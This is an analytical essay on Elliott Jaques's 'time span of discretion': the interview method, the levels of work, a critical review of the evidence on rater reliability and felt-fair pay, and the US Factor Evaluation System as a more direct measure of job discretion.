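The interview begins with what the person must accomplish. Managers tend to describe continuous activities, such as "dealing with customers", that have no end and so no deadline. "Train new operators" counts as a task only once it has a specific objective and a date, as in "train ten new operators a year to the department's minimum standard". Customers or events trigger some tasks. A repair at a car dealership, for example, begins when the customer agrees to it and ends on the promised date.

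Next, the analyst looks for the longest task. The Handbook names three areas to search: work that recurs regularly, development projects, and the induction and training of new subordinates. The analyst keeps asking whether there is a longer task, regardless of which task is typical, most important or hardest. Lee says that the longest task need not be the most difficult, but that it determines the level of the role because the person has to plan and manage everything else within its time frame.

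Some managers believe that a task has no deadline. Global RO's instructor asked one whether a subordinate's constant work on quality should aim at where quality would be in ten years. The manager said that was impossible, and also rejected a week. They narrowed the range from both ends until they arrived at 18 months. This is a rolling target, which means the person always works towards a point the same distance ahead. One school board, for example, expected its elementary school principals to always be working on where their schools would be in 18 months.

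A task can be shorter than the period its plan, target or project covers. If a manager allows two months to write a five-year plan, the task lasts two months. A 12-month sales target might be a single year-long task, but if the manager would object to missing the monthly figures, it is 12 one-month tasks. For a four-year project, the analyst asks who is responsible for the whole project. If the subordinate is, and the manager's checks only guard against wild errors, it is a four-year task. If the subordinate starts each phase only after the manager has accepted the previous one, the manager is responsible for the project and the subordinate's longest task is the longest phase.

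Finally, the analyst rounds the answer. The Handbook allows rounding to the nearest year for time spans of five years or more, to the nearest half-year for those of two to five years, to the nearest week for those between six months and a year, and to the nearest five or ten minutes for those under an hour. Laner and colleagues put the resulting error at around 20% in either direction.

In a live demonstration during Global RO's session, the instructor plays a new subordinate and questions a volunteer manager about the role of employee relations director. The manager's company uses an outside firm for its payroll and employment compliance, and she wants the director to end that arrangement. At first she asks for a plan, which could take up to six months. When the instructor asks what the director should accomplish after that, she says the company should have moved to its new arrangements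 in about 18 months. The instructor asks if there is anything longer. She wonders whether the whole process might take two years, then says she knows the director is capable of more but doesn't want to give "the full leash yet". She also wants the director to become the company's trusted expert, and eventually settles on 18 months for that too. The instructor records a time span of 18 months.

She clearly did not have that figure in mind before the interview. She made several decisions about the role during it, and changed some of them as she talked. Jaques's followers accept this. The instructor compares setting a time span to hanging a picture. Where to hang it is a matter of taste, but once someone has decided, its height above the floor is a fact. Laner and colleagues likewise concluded that the manager, rather than the analyst, does the measuring, from the analyst's first question onwards.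 Time span is objective in the sense that a deadline is an observable fact about what a manager wants, but another manager might have set a different deadline for the same work.

Estimates of how much effort it takes to measure a role vary a lot. Solaas (2003), in *Readings in Global Organization Design*, says one analyst can usually do it in a few minutes. Gould (1985), in *Measuring Levels of Work in Academic Libraries*, studied 37 library jobs and had to interview most of the managers several times. Laner and colleagues found that a manager normally needs more than one explanation of "task" and "review" before giving usable answers. They also warn against simply asking when the manager reviews the work, because few managers will admit to leaving people unsupervised, so they tend to answer with how often they check progress.

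### Roles with one task at a time

In a single-task role, the person must finish one task before starting the next. Lee's examples are a machine operator who makes batches in a fixed order and a clerk who processes documents. These people can't borrow time from a longer assignment, and their deadlines may be only hours away. They can still trade quality for speed, and the manager sees slow work sooner than slightly careless work. For these roles, the analyst returns to the 1956 idea of finding out how long marginally substandard work could go unnoticed.

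Laner and colleagues take an example from Jaques's book *Equitable Payment* (1961). A manager in an accounting firm can't say how many invoices a clerk should check each day, because some take seconds and others more than an hour, so the analyst tries out numbers. One or five a day would be slow, fifty would be very good, and a thousand would be impossibly fast. The manager wouldn't want fewer than 30 and couldn't expect more than 35, so the standard must be 30 to 35 a day.

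A marginally substandard clerk might check 28 or 29 invoices a day instead of at least 30. After two working weeks, the clerk would have checked about 285 instead of at least 300, which the manager might just notice. The manager would need another week or two to be sure that something was wrong. The role's time span is therefore about four working weeks, though each invoice takes far less than a day.

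Managers learn of a problem more often from another department's complaints about delays, or from customer returns, than from checking the work themselves. An analyst who overlooks these indirect warnings will overestimate how long someone can use poor judgment before the manager finds out. If the manager lets someone finish several tasks in a set order before reviewing any of them, the time span covers the whole sequence.

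A skilled job can have a time span much longer than its most obvious task. When a trainee mentioned an airline pilot whose longest task seemed to be a five-hour flight, Global RO's instructor telephoned Jaques to ask how to measure the role. Jaques said that he had last measured airline pilots at 18 months, because it took that long to tell from the record whether a pilot was balancing punctuality against passengers' comfort. He had measured a diamond cutter at six months, for reasons to do with customer relations, although cutting a diamond takes two or three days.

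These are still called time spans, but they don't come from deadlines. Laner and colleagues suspected that Jaques had combined two or even three scales into one, measuring most roles by target completion times and single-task roles by review points.

### The levels of work

Jaques found the boundaries between levels of work by asking people who their real manager was. People in roles with time spans under three months usually named the first person above them whose time span was longer than three months, skipping any supervisors below that point. He found the same pattern at one, two, five, ten and twenty years. He concluded that each interval needs exactly one layer of management, so a large corporation needs no more than seven layers from the chief executive to the shop floor, though many had 12 or 15.

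The table combines the boundaries and roles in Lee with descriptions of the work that Gould takes partly from Ralph Rowbottom and David Billis. Level VIII applies only to giant groups of corporations, which Lee says no one has studied in detail.

| Level | Time span | Typical role | Work it is said to require |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 day to 3 months | Operator, clerk | Produce a prescribed output; choose how to go about it |
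| II | 3 months to 1 year | First-line manager, analyst | Assess each case and decide what it needs |
| III | 1 to 2 years | Department manager | Design systems and procedures for a continuing series of cases |
| IV | 2 to 5 years | Manager of a whole function, such as sales | Find gaps in what the organisation provides and develop new ideas |
| V | 5 to 10 years | President of a business unit | Run a complete business in its market; redefine what it does |
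| VI | 10 to 20 years | Corporate executive vice-president | Anticipate political, economic and social change worldwide |
| VII | 20 to 50 years | Chief executive of a corporation | Direct many business units, with an eye to financial markets and major competitors |
| VIII | 50 to 100 years | Head of a group of such corporations | Not described in detail |

Each role has a single time span that falls somewhere within its level's range. Two business unit presidents with time spans of six and nine years are both at level V, but Lee says their work differs greatly in complexity. A time span exactly on a boundary seems to belong to the higher level. Xray Delta's *Elliot Jaques' Concept of Time-Horizon* puts a general manager with a 24-month time span at level IV, and an executive responsible for building a port and road network over 12 years at level VI.

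The levels vary widely in width. Level I alone covers about a 90-fold range of time spans, while levels II to VI together cover only an 80-fold range, from three months to twenty years. Time span is a ratio scale when read as a length of time, but the levels are only ordinal.

Jaques later tied each level to a way of thinking. Level I requires direct judgment, which means dealing with problems as they arise. In Lee's example, a copying machine's copies come out too pale. The operator changes the toner cartridge, as the manager has instructed, and goes back to the manager if that doesn't work. Level II requires diagnostic accumulation, which means gathering information and working out which pieces matter, as a detective does with clues.

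Level III requires serial processing. Someone reorganising a factory's machine department might consider training the operators section by section or all at once, choose one plan and keep the other in case the first fails. Level IV requires parallel processing, where a person manages several such plans at once and adjusts them to each other. A general sales manager does this when moving money and staff between regions to reach a company-wide target.

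Jaques thought the same four ways of thinking repeat from level V, applied to more complex information. A business unit president at level V uses direct judgment, as at level I, but judges the relations between finance, technology, staff and markets rather than a pale photocopy. An executive at level VI accumulates and diagnoses information about the world outside the company. By the same pattern, level VII would require serial processing and level VIII parallel processing.

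Lee uses "time horizon" to mean the furthest point in the future that a person can conceptualise. In Jaques's theory, someone can fill a role only if their time horizon is at least as long as the role's time span. This meaning of "time horizon" is unrelated to the time horizon that METR calculates for an AI agent.

Jaques refused to use the descriptions of work to decide which level a role belongs to. According to Harald Solaas, whom Christian (2004) quotes in *Time Span of Discretion Matters, and not Complexity*, Jaques "absolutely rejected" judging a role's size from the problems its holder had to handle. Gould did use the description of the work to choose between levels when a library job's time span fell close to a boundary.

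The difference matters for short, open-ended work. Suppose a researcher's longest assignment is to find out, within two weeks, why a model's training is unstable. The researcher must decide which causes to suspect and what the evidence means, which sounds like the diagnosis of level II. But a time span of two weeks puts the role at level I, where the manager supposedly describes the path and the likely obstacles in advance. Jaques's followers would answer that time span measures roles, and that a capable researcher normally has longer assignments too, but they don't offer a corresponding measure for tasks. Lee writes that people can describe differences in task complexity, but that no one yet knows how to measure them.

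### A research engineer on both scales

Suppose the lead researcher at an AI company gives a research engineer three assignments. For simplicity, assume the engineer needs as many working hours as any skilled person would, so those hours equal the human time.

| Assignment | Human time | Target completion time |
|---|---|---|
| Repair a script that loads training data incorrectly | 6 hours | 2 days |
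| Compare two ways of reducing the memory a training run uses | 30 hours | 3 weeks |
| Find out whether small experiments predict which changes will help large models | 120 hours | 7 months |

The time-horizon scale treats these as three separate tasks, with lengths of 6, 30 and 120 hours. It doesn't give the engineer's role a score, but it can be used to predict a particular agent's chance of completing each task, regardless of the deadlines. Suppose an agent has a 50% time horizon of 30 hours, and its success rate falls with task length as steeply as that of the invented agent in the earlier example (β = 0.561). It would have about a 79% chance of repairing the script, a 50% chance of completing the memory comparison and a 25% chance of completing the study of small experiments.

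On Jaques's scale, only the role gets a score. The longest target completion time among its tasks is seven months, so the role has a time span of seven months and is at level II. Removing the script and the memory comparison would not change the result.

Seven months contain about 1,200 working hours, and the study needs only a tenth of them. The engineer could spend four hours a week on it, or ignore it for six months and then finish it in three weeks of full-time work. Jaques thought the burden of the role lay largely in decisions like these. If the engineer keeps putting the study off to deal with more urgent requests, the lead may not notice a problem until the results are late or hurried.

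Changing the assignment can move one measure and leave the other where it was:

| Change to the 120-hour study | Human time | Time span and level of the role |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 hours | 7 months, level II |
| It needs five times as much work by the same date | 600 hours | 7 months, level II |
| The lead allows 14 months | 120 hours | 14 months, level III |
| The engineer must get approval after each of three ten-week stages | 120 hours in all | 10 weeks, level I |

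In the last row, the study counts as three separate tasks on Jaques's scale because the lead is now responsible for the project as a whole. The engineer may run the same experiments but has to satisfy the lead before going on.

The 1956 definition could give yet another answer. If another team started using the engineer's early results after two months and would soon notice even slight unreliability, poor judgment on the study could continue for only about two months. The role would then have a time span of two months and belong to level I. Under the 1964 definition, the time span would still be seven months, because the lead hasn't changed the deadline.

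Now suppose the lead lists every experiment in advance, with its settings and the statistical test to apply, so the engineer only has to start each run when processors are free. The study now requires almost no research judgment from the engineer. It still takes 120 hours of work and is still due in seven months, so its human time and the role's time span are unchanged.

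## Does time span of discretion measure what it claims to?

Jaques and his followers claim that analysts who measure the time span of the same role get about the same answer, that time span predicts the pay people consider fair, and that the levels of work begin and end at the same time spans in every organisation. They also claim that a longer time span means more discretion, and this claim matters most for measuring autonomy.

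Much of the evidence is in old theses and out-of-print books. The fullest guide to it is Craddock's *Requisite Organization Annotated Bibliography* (2014), which lists 134 doctoral theses on Jaques's theory. Craddock is an advocate who calls the theory "fundamental to the future of organization studies" and tends to look for excuses when a result is unfavourable. But he reports such results, usually with enough numbers for a reader to check his conclusions.

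Most of the results are correlations. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together along an exact straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for, so 0.9 corresponds to 81% and 0.3 to 9%.

### Do raters agree?

Laner and colleagues tried the method for about 18 months and found that equally competent analysts got different time spans for the same wage-earning jobs, sometimes differing by more than Jaques's rounding rules allow. For roles with one task at a time, they knew no analyst who would defend even his own results with complete confidence. Agreement was much better for managers' jobs, partly because Jaques allows more rounding there, and probably also because managers' work fits the method's concepts better. Laner and colleagues don't quantify the agreement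 at either level.

This is awkward for Jaques, who rejected job evaluation because it was subjective. Laner and colleagues point to several studies from the 1940s in which trained raters agreed very closely when they scored jobs with points. In one, the results of different companies' schemes correlated at 0.89 to 0.97. So for ordinary wage-earning jobs, job evaluation had the better record of reliability, though a points scheme can be reliable and still reward the wrong things.

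Carraher and Carraher (2005), in *Felt Fair Pay of Small to Medium-Sized Enterprise Owners*, cite a 1969 critique by Hellriegel and French, who also had trouble measuring time span and felt-fair pay. Carraher and Carraher say this difficulty has limited the use of Jaques's work, but they also list researchers who reported success. Success here means obtaining a figure, which is a weaker result than a second analyst obtaining the same figure.

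Gould could not get a time span for four of the 17 professional librarians in his study. He says that measurement fails where lines of authority are weak, or where the supposed manager works at the same level as the subordinate. He treats such failures as a sign that something is wrong with the organisation. He may be right, but then a failed measurement never counts against the method. The failures also suggest that the method works worst among professionals who largely direct their own work, whose discretion would be especially interesting to measure.

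Managers and their subordinates can disagree about time span too. *Application of Time Span Boundaries and Managerial Strata to Military Organizations* (Worth and Brooks, 1983) reports interviews with US Army commanders of companies, battalions and brigades, and with officers in equivalent Coast Guard positions. Superiors described longer time spans for their subordinates than the subordinates thought they had. The subordinates felt that their superiors gave them as much latitude as possible, but that others had already fixed firing-range dates, fuel and ammunition supplies, and maintenance standards. Jaques's method accepts the superior's answer, but the subordinate's seems at least as relevant to how much the subordinate can really decide.

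Laner and colleagues raise the further problem that a role may not have one true time span. Jaques says to count only the tasks that a manager currently assigns. If "currently" means this month, the result changes with the workload. If it means "usually", the analyst depends on the manager's memory and has to decide how far back to go. Managers also lengthen or shorten assignments as they learn what a person can do, so two careful analysts who visit six months apart could get different results and both be right.

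Even small disagreements can change a role's level. With the 20% error that Laner and colleagues calculated from Jaques's rounding rules, a role with a true time span of three months could be measured at anywhere from about ten weeks (level I) to about sixteen weeks (level II).

### Does time span predict pay?

Jaques relied mainly on felt-fair pay to show that time span is valid. The table gives the main results that Craddock lists, leaving out repeat analyses of the same roles. The results come from Jaques's own study, work by his Brunel University colleagues Evans, Krimpas and Miller, a separate study by Miller, and theses by Atchison, Richardson, Gould and Boals.

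| Sample | Researcher | Correlation of time span with felt-fair pay |
|---|---|---|
| 70 roles at Glacier, from hourly worker to general manager | Jaques | 0.90 to 0.94 |
| 125 roles in ten other British organisations | Evans, Krimpas and Miller | 0.84 |
| 108 scientists, engineers and mathematicians at two US Navy research sites | Atchison | 0.90 |
| 180 middle managers | Richardson | 0.86 |
| 40 academic librarians and assistants | Miller | 0.84 |
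| 33 staff in four academic libraries | Gould | 0.95 |
| 55 public library staff | Boals | 0.91 |

These are very high correlations for research on people at work. The largest of these studies, *Fair Pay and Work* (Richardson, 1971), took place at the Honeywell Corporation. The publisher describes it as a controlled experiment demonstrating a direct relationship between time span and felt-fair pay. But a correlation can't show that one causes the other. Testing that would require lengthening the assignments in some roles, leaving others alone, and seeing whether people's idea of fair pay changed.

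The British figure is less reliable than it looks because it depends heavily on how analysts handle the data. The original analysis fitted a cubic curve and gave 0.84. In a master's thesis, Cameron reworked the data with a straight line and got 0.59, though Craddock suspects that she counted some roles twice. Theocarakis later reanalysed Krimpas's data, also with a straight line, and got 0.97. A straight line is a special case of a cubic curve, so it can't fit the same numbers better. The analysts must have used different roles or transformed the figures differently.

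In *Level of work and felt fair pay* (1999), Carraher and Chait studied 152 public-sector employees in two samples. They found that the amount of work in a role, in Jaques's sense, predicted actual pay, and that people's answers about fair pay were stable over three months. Craddock reports the study's correlation between time span and felt-fair pay as 0.86 and includes it in his average of 0.89. But according to his own notes, 0.86 is a multiple correlation, which measures how well several predictors do together. Time span accounted for 35% of the variation, which would correspond to a correlation of about 0.59 for time span alone. Carraher and Chait also used a questionnaire instead of the manager's interview, and expressed felt-fair pay as the gap between actual and deserved pay, so their result isn't directly comparable with those in the table.

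Almost all the high correlations come from samples that cover several levels of work. The link is much weaker within level I. Cameron found a correlation of 0.32 among 185 employees below managerial level in eight British firms, and Theocarakis found 0.38 for 46 roles in a single firm, nearly all of them at level I. Time span therefore accounted for 10% to 14% of the variation in what these people thought fair. Correlations usually shrink when a sample covers a narrow range, but level I is proportionally by far the widest level.

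Laner and colleagues saw the same pattern in charts that Jaques's collaborators had published. People with the same time span disagreed most about fair pay at the bottom of the organisation, and agreed more as roles became managerial. Laner and colleagues concluded that wage earners also expect pay for physical effort, qualifications, experience and ingenuity. Wage earners at Glacier refused to let time span replace job evaluation, even on a trial basis.

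McGee's 1984 thesis found a low correlation, 0.31, in more senior roles. It studied 62 American school administrators whose time spans averaged just over a year. Craddock suggests that McGee misunderstood time span, misapplied the method or studied a chaotic organisation, and cites two other studies of schools that contradict the result. Any of these explanations could be true, but Craddock doesn't look as hard for mistakes in the studies that found correlations of 0.9.

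Milkovich and Campbell (1972) tested Jaques's more precise prediction that people at the same level of work would name fair rates of pay within about 5% of each other. They asked 167 keypunch operators, women who typed data onto cards, in several firms what pay would be fair. The answers had a standard deviation of 12.8% of the average. If they followed a bell curve, only about three in ten were within 5% of the average. However, the study assumed, without measuring, that everyone with this job title had the same time span. The operators' time spans may have differed, so the result counts more against the precision Jaques claimed than against time span itself.

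Carraher and Carraher also list Gordon's 1969 evaluation of Jaques's pay studies among the work on problems with time span. According to Craddock, Gordon proposed ways to test the theory on data that Jaques had not collected. Nystrom used one of them in 1973 on a random sample of 100 people from an American database of career pay. He found that Jaques's curves described how their pay rose over their careers. This independently supports Jaques's account of careers, but Nystrom didn't measure the time span of anyone's job.

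### Does pay show more than rank?

People in higher positions generally have longer assignments and higher pay. Time span and felt-fair pay could therefore correlate simply because both rise with rank.

Time span rises with rank. In a 1971 Berkeley thesis covering 29 roles, from hourly worker to supervisor, Kvålseth found correlations of 0.93 between time span and the ranking of roles and 0.96 between time span and actual pay. Hansen, another Berkeley student, compared time span with military rank on Canadian bases and found correlations of 0.96 in the air force, 0.84 in the army and 0.74 in the navy. Craddock gives an average correlation of 0.87 for such studies.

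Judgments of fair pay also follow rank, even among people who don't do the jobs. In a 1964 laboratory experiment by Kuethe and Levenson, 110 college students judged fair pay for different positions, and their answers correlated at 0.90 with the positions' level in the hierarchy. In 1979, Mahoney found correlations of 0.88 to 0.94 among students and among professionals who set pay. These results show that someone can produce a typical felt-fair pay scale with no experience of the discretion in a job, though Craddock treats them as support for Jaques.

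A partial correlation estimates how strongly two quantities go together once a third is held constant. Craddock's averages are 0.89 between time span and felt-fair pay, 0.87 between time span and rank, and 0.915 between felt-fair pay and rank. The partial correlation between time span and felt-fair pay, with rank held constant, is

(0.89 − 0.87 × 0.915) / √((1 − 0.87²)(1 − 0.915²)) ≈ 0.47

On these figures, time span would account for about 22% of the variation in felt-fair pay among people of the same rank. This is a rough calculation, because the three averages come from different samples and errors in measuring rank would inflate the result. But the implied correlation is much closer to those found within level I than to 0.89.

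Jaques could reply that organisations set a role's rank and pay because of its time span, so holding rank constant removes part of the effect he was trying to show. The best test would compare roles whose rank and time span don't match, such as a junior post with a three-year project and a senior post with nothing longer than six months. If people in the junior post named higher pay as fair than people in the senior post did, rank could not explain the difference.

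The best-known contrary study doesn't settle the matter either. In 1967 Goodman reported correlations of 0.10 and 0.20 between organisational level and two measures of time among 141 managers. But the measures were of how much the managers cared about the future and how far ahead they thought, which are traits of people, while time span is a property of a role. Gould and Craddock both reject the study for this reason. Craddock nevertheless counts Goodman's recalculated figures of 0.75 and 0.91, which used Jaques's definition of level, as evidence for time span, but the study can't be evidence for or against time span because it didn't measure it.

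People's current pay might also influence what they call fair. In a Harvard Business School thesis, Hunt (1967) found a correlation of 0.82 between the two. But felt-fair pay can't depend only on current pay, since half of the people Hunt interviewed thought their pay or their work was inadequate. In Miller's study of librarians, felt-fair pay had a correlation of 0.84 with time span and 0.80 with actual pay. With only 40 people, that difference is too small to show which was the better predictor.

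The order of the interviews could also matter. Gould asked library staff about fair pay before he interviewed their managers, so he knew the staff's answers when he helped the managers settle on deadlines. Nothing suggests he steered them, but an interviewer who suggests figures to narrow down a vague answer can influence it without meaning to. Having someone who hadn't heard the pay figures interview the managers would have removed this doubt.

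### Do the levels have real boundaries?

To show that the levels are real, a researcher would have to measure many roles without using Jaques's boundaries and then find that something changes abruptly at three months, one year, two years and so on. The alternative is that work becomes gradually more complex as time spans get longer, and Jaques divided a continuous scale into convenient bands.

Gould reports finding distinct levels of work corresponding to levels I to III. But he used Jaques's boundaries to sort the roles, so any set of time spans from two weeks to 18 months would have produced the same three levels. The time spans he measured took only seven values: half a month and 1, 2, 3, 6, 12 and 18 months. Three roles fell exactly on the three-month boundary, and Gould used the descriptions of the work to put the two nonprofessional roles at level I and the professional one at level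 II.

He also found professional and nonprofessional jobs side by side at level II, which is consistent with Jaques's view that job titles are a poor guide to the level of work. Gould noticed that the work became much more complex as time spans increased, and no role's description seriously contradicted its time span. That is some evidence that time span reflects complexity, though the same person judged both. It isn't evidence of a sudden change at three months.

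Worth and Brooks's results look more striking because the most common time spans fell exactly where levels II, III and IV begin: three months for company commanders, one year for battalion commanders and two years for brigade commanders. Worth and Brooks took this as support for the theory, though they describe their work as a pilot study that can't establish a finding.

The planning calendar may explain these figures. Company commanders' longest task was managing a quarterly supply fund, and battalion commanders' longest tasks followed annual directives. An organisation that plans by the quarter and the year will have many three-month and one-year tasks whether or not work has natural levels. Current battalion and brigade commanders also both had time spans of one to two years, so the ranges overlapped.

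The main review of the later version of Jaques's theory is Zaccaro's *Models and Theories of Executive Leadership* (1996), which the US Army Research Institute published after about ten years of its own research on senior leaders. By then the theory was called Stratified Systems Theory and had come to describe how people think at each level. Zaccaro found substantial evidence that executives' work differs in kind from that of lower-level leaders. He also found evidence, mostly from outside the military, that organisations perform better when their executives can handle more complex ideas. A gradual shift from the bottom to the top could produce both findings, so neither supports seven or eight levels with fixed boundaries.

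The later theory also makes predictions about careers. Jaques drew curves showing how a person's time horizon, in his sense, should grow with age, so that an assessor could estimate a 25-year-old's eventual level. His colleague Gillian Stamp developed an assessment called Career Path Appreciation, which Zaccaro reviews as a measure of people's capacity for complex thought. Hunt's thesis confirmed the shape of the curves, but it relied on employees' judgments of their own capacity and estimates of how it would grow, and didn't follow them through their careers. Even an accurate forecast of who gets promoted would validate a measure of people, without showing that time span measures the discretion in their jobs.

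### Does a longer time span mean more discretion?

Laner and colleagues accept that a time span is an objective measurement, but that doesn't show that its length is proportional to the amount of discretion. They describe three kinds of indirect evidence that it is. Time spans get longer higher up the hierarchy, people with similar time spans name similar amounts as fair pay, and organisations with irregular patterns of time spans have more conflict and dissatisfaction. They think this evidence supports Jaques, but all of it would also fit if time span measured importance, seniority or trust.

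The evidence on very short time spans is more directly about discretion. Companies that measured shop-floor jobs found that they had divided some so finely that almost no discretion was left, and that the workers were keenly aware of having become like machines. Turner and Lawrence reported in 1965 that time spans of less than half a day were associated with low job satisfaction. A very short time span may therefore be a good sign that a job leaves little to decide.

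A long time span is harder to interpret, because a long assignment may need few decisions. The research engineer who follows a complete list of experiments for seven months has the same time span as one who designs the whole study. Worth and Brooks found a real example in the company commander's role, where every task lasted two or three weeks except managing the quarterly supply fund. That task put the role at level II instead of level I. Yet the authority over these longest tasks lay higher up, and the commanders regarded such work as housekeeping. They worried instead about gunnery, fitness and readiness for combat.

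War makes the problem worse. Jaques said his time spans apply to peacetime and become shorter in war. A company commander under fire may have to make many difficult decisions in an hour, with no one to consult and lives at stake. If discretion is measured by the length of assignments, that commander has less of it than one managing a supply budget back at the base.

One reply uses Jaques's 1956 definition, under which time span is how long slightly poor judgment could continue before the manager noticed. Following a list is not judgment, and anyone can check the engineer's experiments against the list at any time. The engineer still decides when to start each run, but a manager would probably notice poor decisions about that within weeks. The fully specified study would therefore no longer give the role a time span of seven months.

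This reply answers the example but has two weaknesses. First, an analyst who uses the 1964 definition, which Jaques came to recommend for most roles, would still record seven months. Laner and colleagues thought the older method was slower but more trustworthy.

The time it takes to discover poor judgment also depends on how quickly results appear. Suppose a city gardener's only real choice is which of two kinds of tree to plant along a street. If the worse kind starts to fail after ten years, poor judgment can go unnoticed until then. An emergency doctor makes dozens of uncertain decisions during a shift, and colleagues may see the results of many of them within days. Under the 1956 definition, the gardener has the longer time span despite having less to decide.

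Random variation has a similar effect. Suppose the clerk who should check at least 30 invoices a day averages 28.5, and the manager notices only when the total shortfall is twice the usual random variation in the total. The manager would notice after (2*s*/*d*)² days, where *s* is the standard deviation of the daily count and *d* is the average daily shortfall. With a standard deviation of three invoices, that is 16 working days. If the invoices varied more in difficulty and the standard deviation were six, it would be 64 working days, or almost three months. The clerk would have no more choices than before, but the role's time span would be four times as long and close to level II.

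Both definitions measure something useful. The 1964 definition measures how far ahead a manager expects someone to plan and balance their work, and the 1956 definition measures how long an organisation is exposed to someone's judgment before it can correct them. A company might reasonably pay more for either, and want to know both before trusting anyone with a role. But time span measures only how long judgment goes unchecked, which is a separate quantity from how much judgment a task requires.

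### Is time span a ratio scale?

A two-year time span is twice as long as a one-year span, but it is disputed whether a role with the longer span has twice the responsibility or discretion.

Jaques's own figures for fair pay count against this. Worth and Brooks reproduce his scale, which gives these amounts for the early 1980s:

| Time span | Fair pay |
|---|---|
| 3 months | $23,000 |
| 1 year | $35,000 |
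| 2 years | $65,000 |
| 5 years | $120,000 |
| 10 years | $225,000 |
| 20 years | $450,000 |

When time span quadruples from three months to one year, felt-fair pay becomes about 1.5 times as high, but when it quadruples from five years to twenty, felt-fair pay becomes 3.75 times as high. If felt-fair pay reflects how much responsibility people feel, the same multiple of time means different amounts of responsibility at different points on the scale. If it doesn't, felt-fair pay loses most of its value as evidence for time span.

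Theocarakis's results for 49 roles also suggest that responsibility isn't proportional to time span. The correlation between time span and organisational level was 0.75, but it rose to 0.93 when he used the logarithm of time span. Each step up the hierarchy multiplied the time span by a roughly similar factor instead of adding a similar number of months. The logarithm might therefore be a reasonable scale of rank, at least in that sample. But none of these studies measured discretion separately, so they can't show that equal steps in time span or its logarithm are equal steps in discretion.

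### How much of the support comes from advocates?

The table of felt-fair pay results covers 611 roles. Jaques and the Brunel collaborators measured 235 of them, or 38%. Doctoral students measured most of the rest, so the main correlation doesn't depend only on Jaques's own measurements. But not all of these students were independent of him. Richardson's book appeared in the official Glacier Project series, alongside books by Jaques and Wilfred Brown, Glacier's chief executive.

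Craddock acknowledges that Jaques's original sample consisted of people whose roles Jaques had already examined, not a random selection. Jaques worked at Glacier for 17 years, and Craddock suggests that the staff may have learned his ideas and compared notes. Staff who knew the theory might well have given answers that fitted it. John Child complained in 1969 that the Glacier research lacked comprehensive statistics and that readers had to trust Jaques's account of events. Krimpas's book gave more complete figures six years later.

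The military evidence also has close ties to Jaques. Worth and Brooks learned the interview from him before their pilot study. Jacobs, who directed the Army's research programme on senior leaders, describes six years of work on the theory, "much of it by Professor Jaques himself". Consultants have collected much more data for companies and government agencies, but Gould notes that much of it is proprietary, so outsiders can't check it.

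Craddock's count of 134 theses also overstates how often researchers have tested the theory. It includes any thesis that used or extended the theory or applied its methods. At least 13 of the theses come from Brunel, where Jaques directed a research institute and many of the candidates worked. Craddock says that no one has done a controlled study of organisations before and after they adopted the theory.

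Laner and colleagues give the most useful assessment, since they tested the method in the field and reported both strengths and faults. One of them, Crossman, was developing an alternative measure based on the resources a person can commit, so they had a stake in the comparison. Even so, they called time span a valuable tool and the only method then available for comparing responsibility up to the top of an organisation. They expected further progress to come more from finding other measurable dimensions of discretion than from refining this one.

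### The verdict on each claim

The claim that raters agree is partly supported. Analysts seem to agree reasonably well about managers' roles but poorly about roles in which people do one task at a time. Testing the claim requires a study in which two analysts independently measure the same roles and report how closely their results match.

The claim that time span predicts pay is well supported across a whole hierarchy but poorly supported within level I. Rank could account for most of the high correlations, so they are weak evidence that time span measures discretion.

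The claim that the levels have fixed boundaries is unproven. Work near the top of an organisation probably does differ in kind from work near the bottom, but the library and military results don't require a boundary at three months or one year, and planning by the calendar could produce the same clusters.

The claim that time span measures discretion is not supported as a general claim. A job with a time span of a few hours probably leaves little to decide. But a time span of several years means that the deadline is distant or that mistakes would take a long time to show, and either can be true of work that needs very little judgment.

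## Which other workplace measures rate discretion more directly?

An engineer who follows a seven-month list of experiments has the same time span as one who designs the study, because both have the same deadline. Other measures avoid this problem by having someone judge how much freedom a job leaves the worker. The most detailed come from job evaluation, the points method of setting pay that Jaques wanted to replace. Psychologists have also written questionnaires that ask workers about their autonomy, and in 1986 Robert Wood proposed measuring a task's complexity by counting its parts.

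### The Factor Evaluation System

The US government puts most of its white-collar jobs into 15 grades, from GS-1 to GS-15, which determine pay. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) writes the grading standards, and agencies apply them to their own jobs. Under the strictest set of standards, the Factor Evaluation System, a classifier scores a job on nine factors and converts the total into a grade, so that 2,755 to 3,150 points, for example, makes a job GS-12. According to *Federal Job Classification* (1995), a study by Congress's audit agency, GAO, the system then covered almost a third of full-time permanent white-collar staff.

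The classifier works from a written job description or from a desk audit, which means interviewing the job's holder and the supervisor and watching the work. Three of the nine factors concern discretion:

| Level | Supervisory controls | Guidelines | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detailed instructions; the employee asks about anything they don't cover (25 points) | Detailed rules cover everything important (25) | Little or no choice about what to do (25) |
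| 2 | The supervisor says in general what to do and decides unfamiliar cases (125) | The employee picks among established procedures (125) | A few easily recognised situations (75) |
| 3 | The supervisor defines objectives and deadlines; the employee plans the steps (275) | Guidelines have gaps and need interpreting (275) | Many alternatives, to choose from after analysis (150) |
| 4 | The supervisor sets overall objectives and resources (450) | Guidelines are scarce; the employee may develop new methods (450) | Unusual circumstances, incomplete or conflicting data (225) |
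| 5 | The supervisor gives only a broad mission (650) | Only broad policy or basic legislation (650) | Major uncertainty about approach or interpretation (325) |
| 6 | – | – | Largely undefined issues (450) |

Levels 3 and 4 of supervisory controls show how the scale works. At level 3, the supervisor makes assignments by "defining objectives, priorities, and deadlines". At level 4, the supervisor only "sets the overall objectives and resources available", then works out the projects and deadlines with the employee. The supervisor usually checks finished level 3 work for technical soundness, but reviews level 4 work "only from an overall standpoint", such as whether it meets the need.

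These factors easily separate the two engineers. The engineer given a complete list of experiments would be at level 1 for both supervisory controls and guidelines, for a total of 50 points. The engineer given an objective and some processors, who has to devise the method, would probably be at level 4 on both, for 900 points. The deadline doesn't affect either score. The 850-point difference is worth about two grades in the upper half of the scale.

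The complexity factor measures discretion less directly, because it also covers how difficult the work is to perform. A job could gain points for intricate procedures that leave little to decide. The overall grade is even less direct, because the knowledge a job requires can earn up to 1,850 of the 4,480 possible points, slightly more than the three factors in the table combined. The separate factor scores are therefore more useful than the grade for measuring discretion.

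The points also suggest more precision than the levels have. The levels are ordinal, and OPM chose the points to set pay, so an employee with 650 points for supervisory controls doesn't have 26 times the freedom of one with 25.

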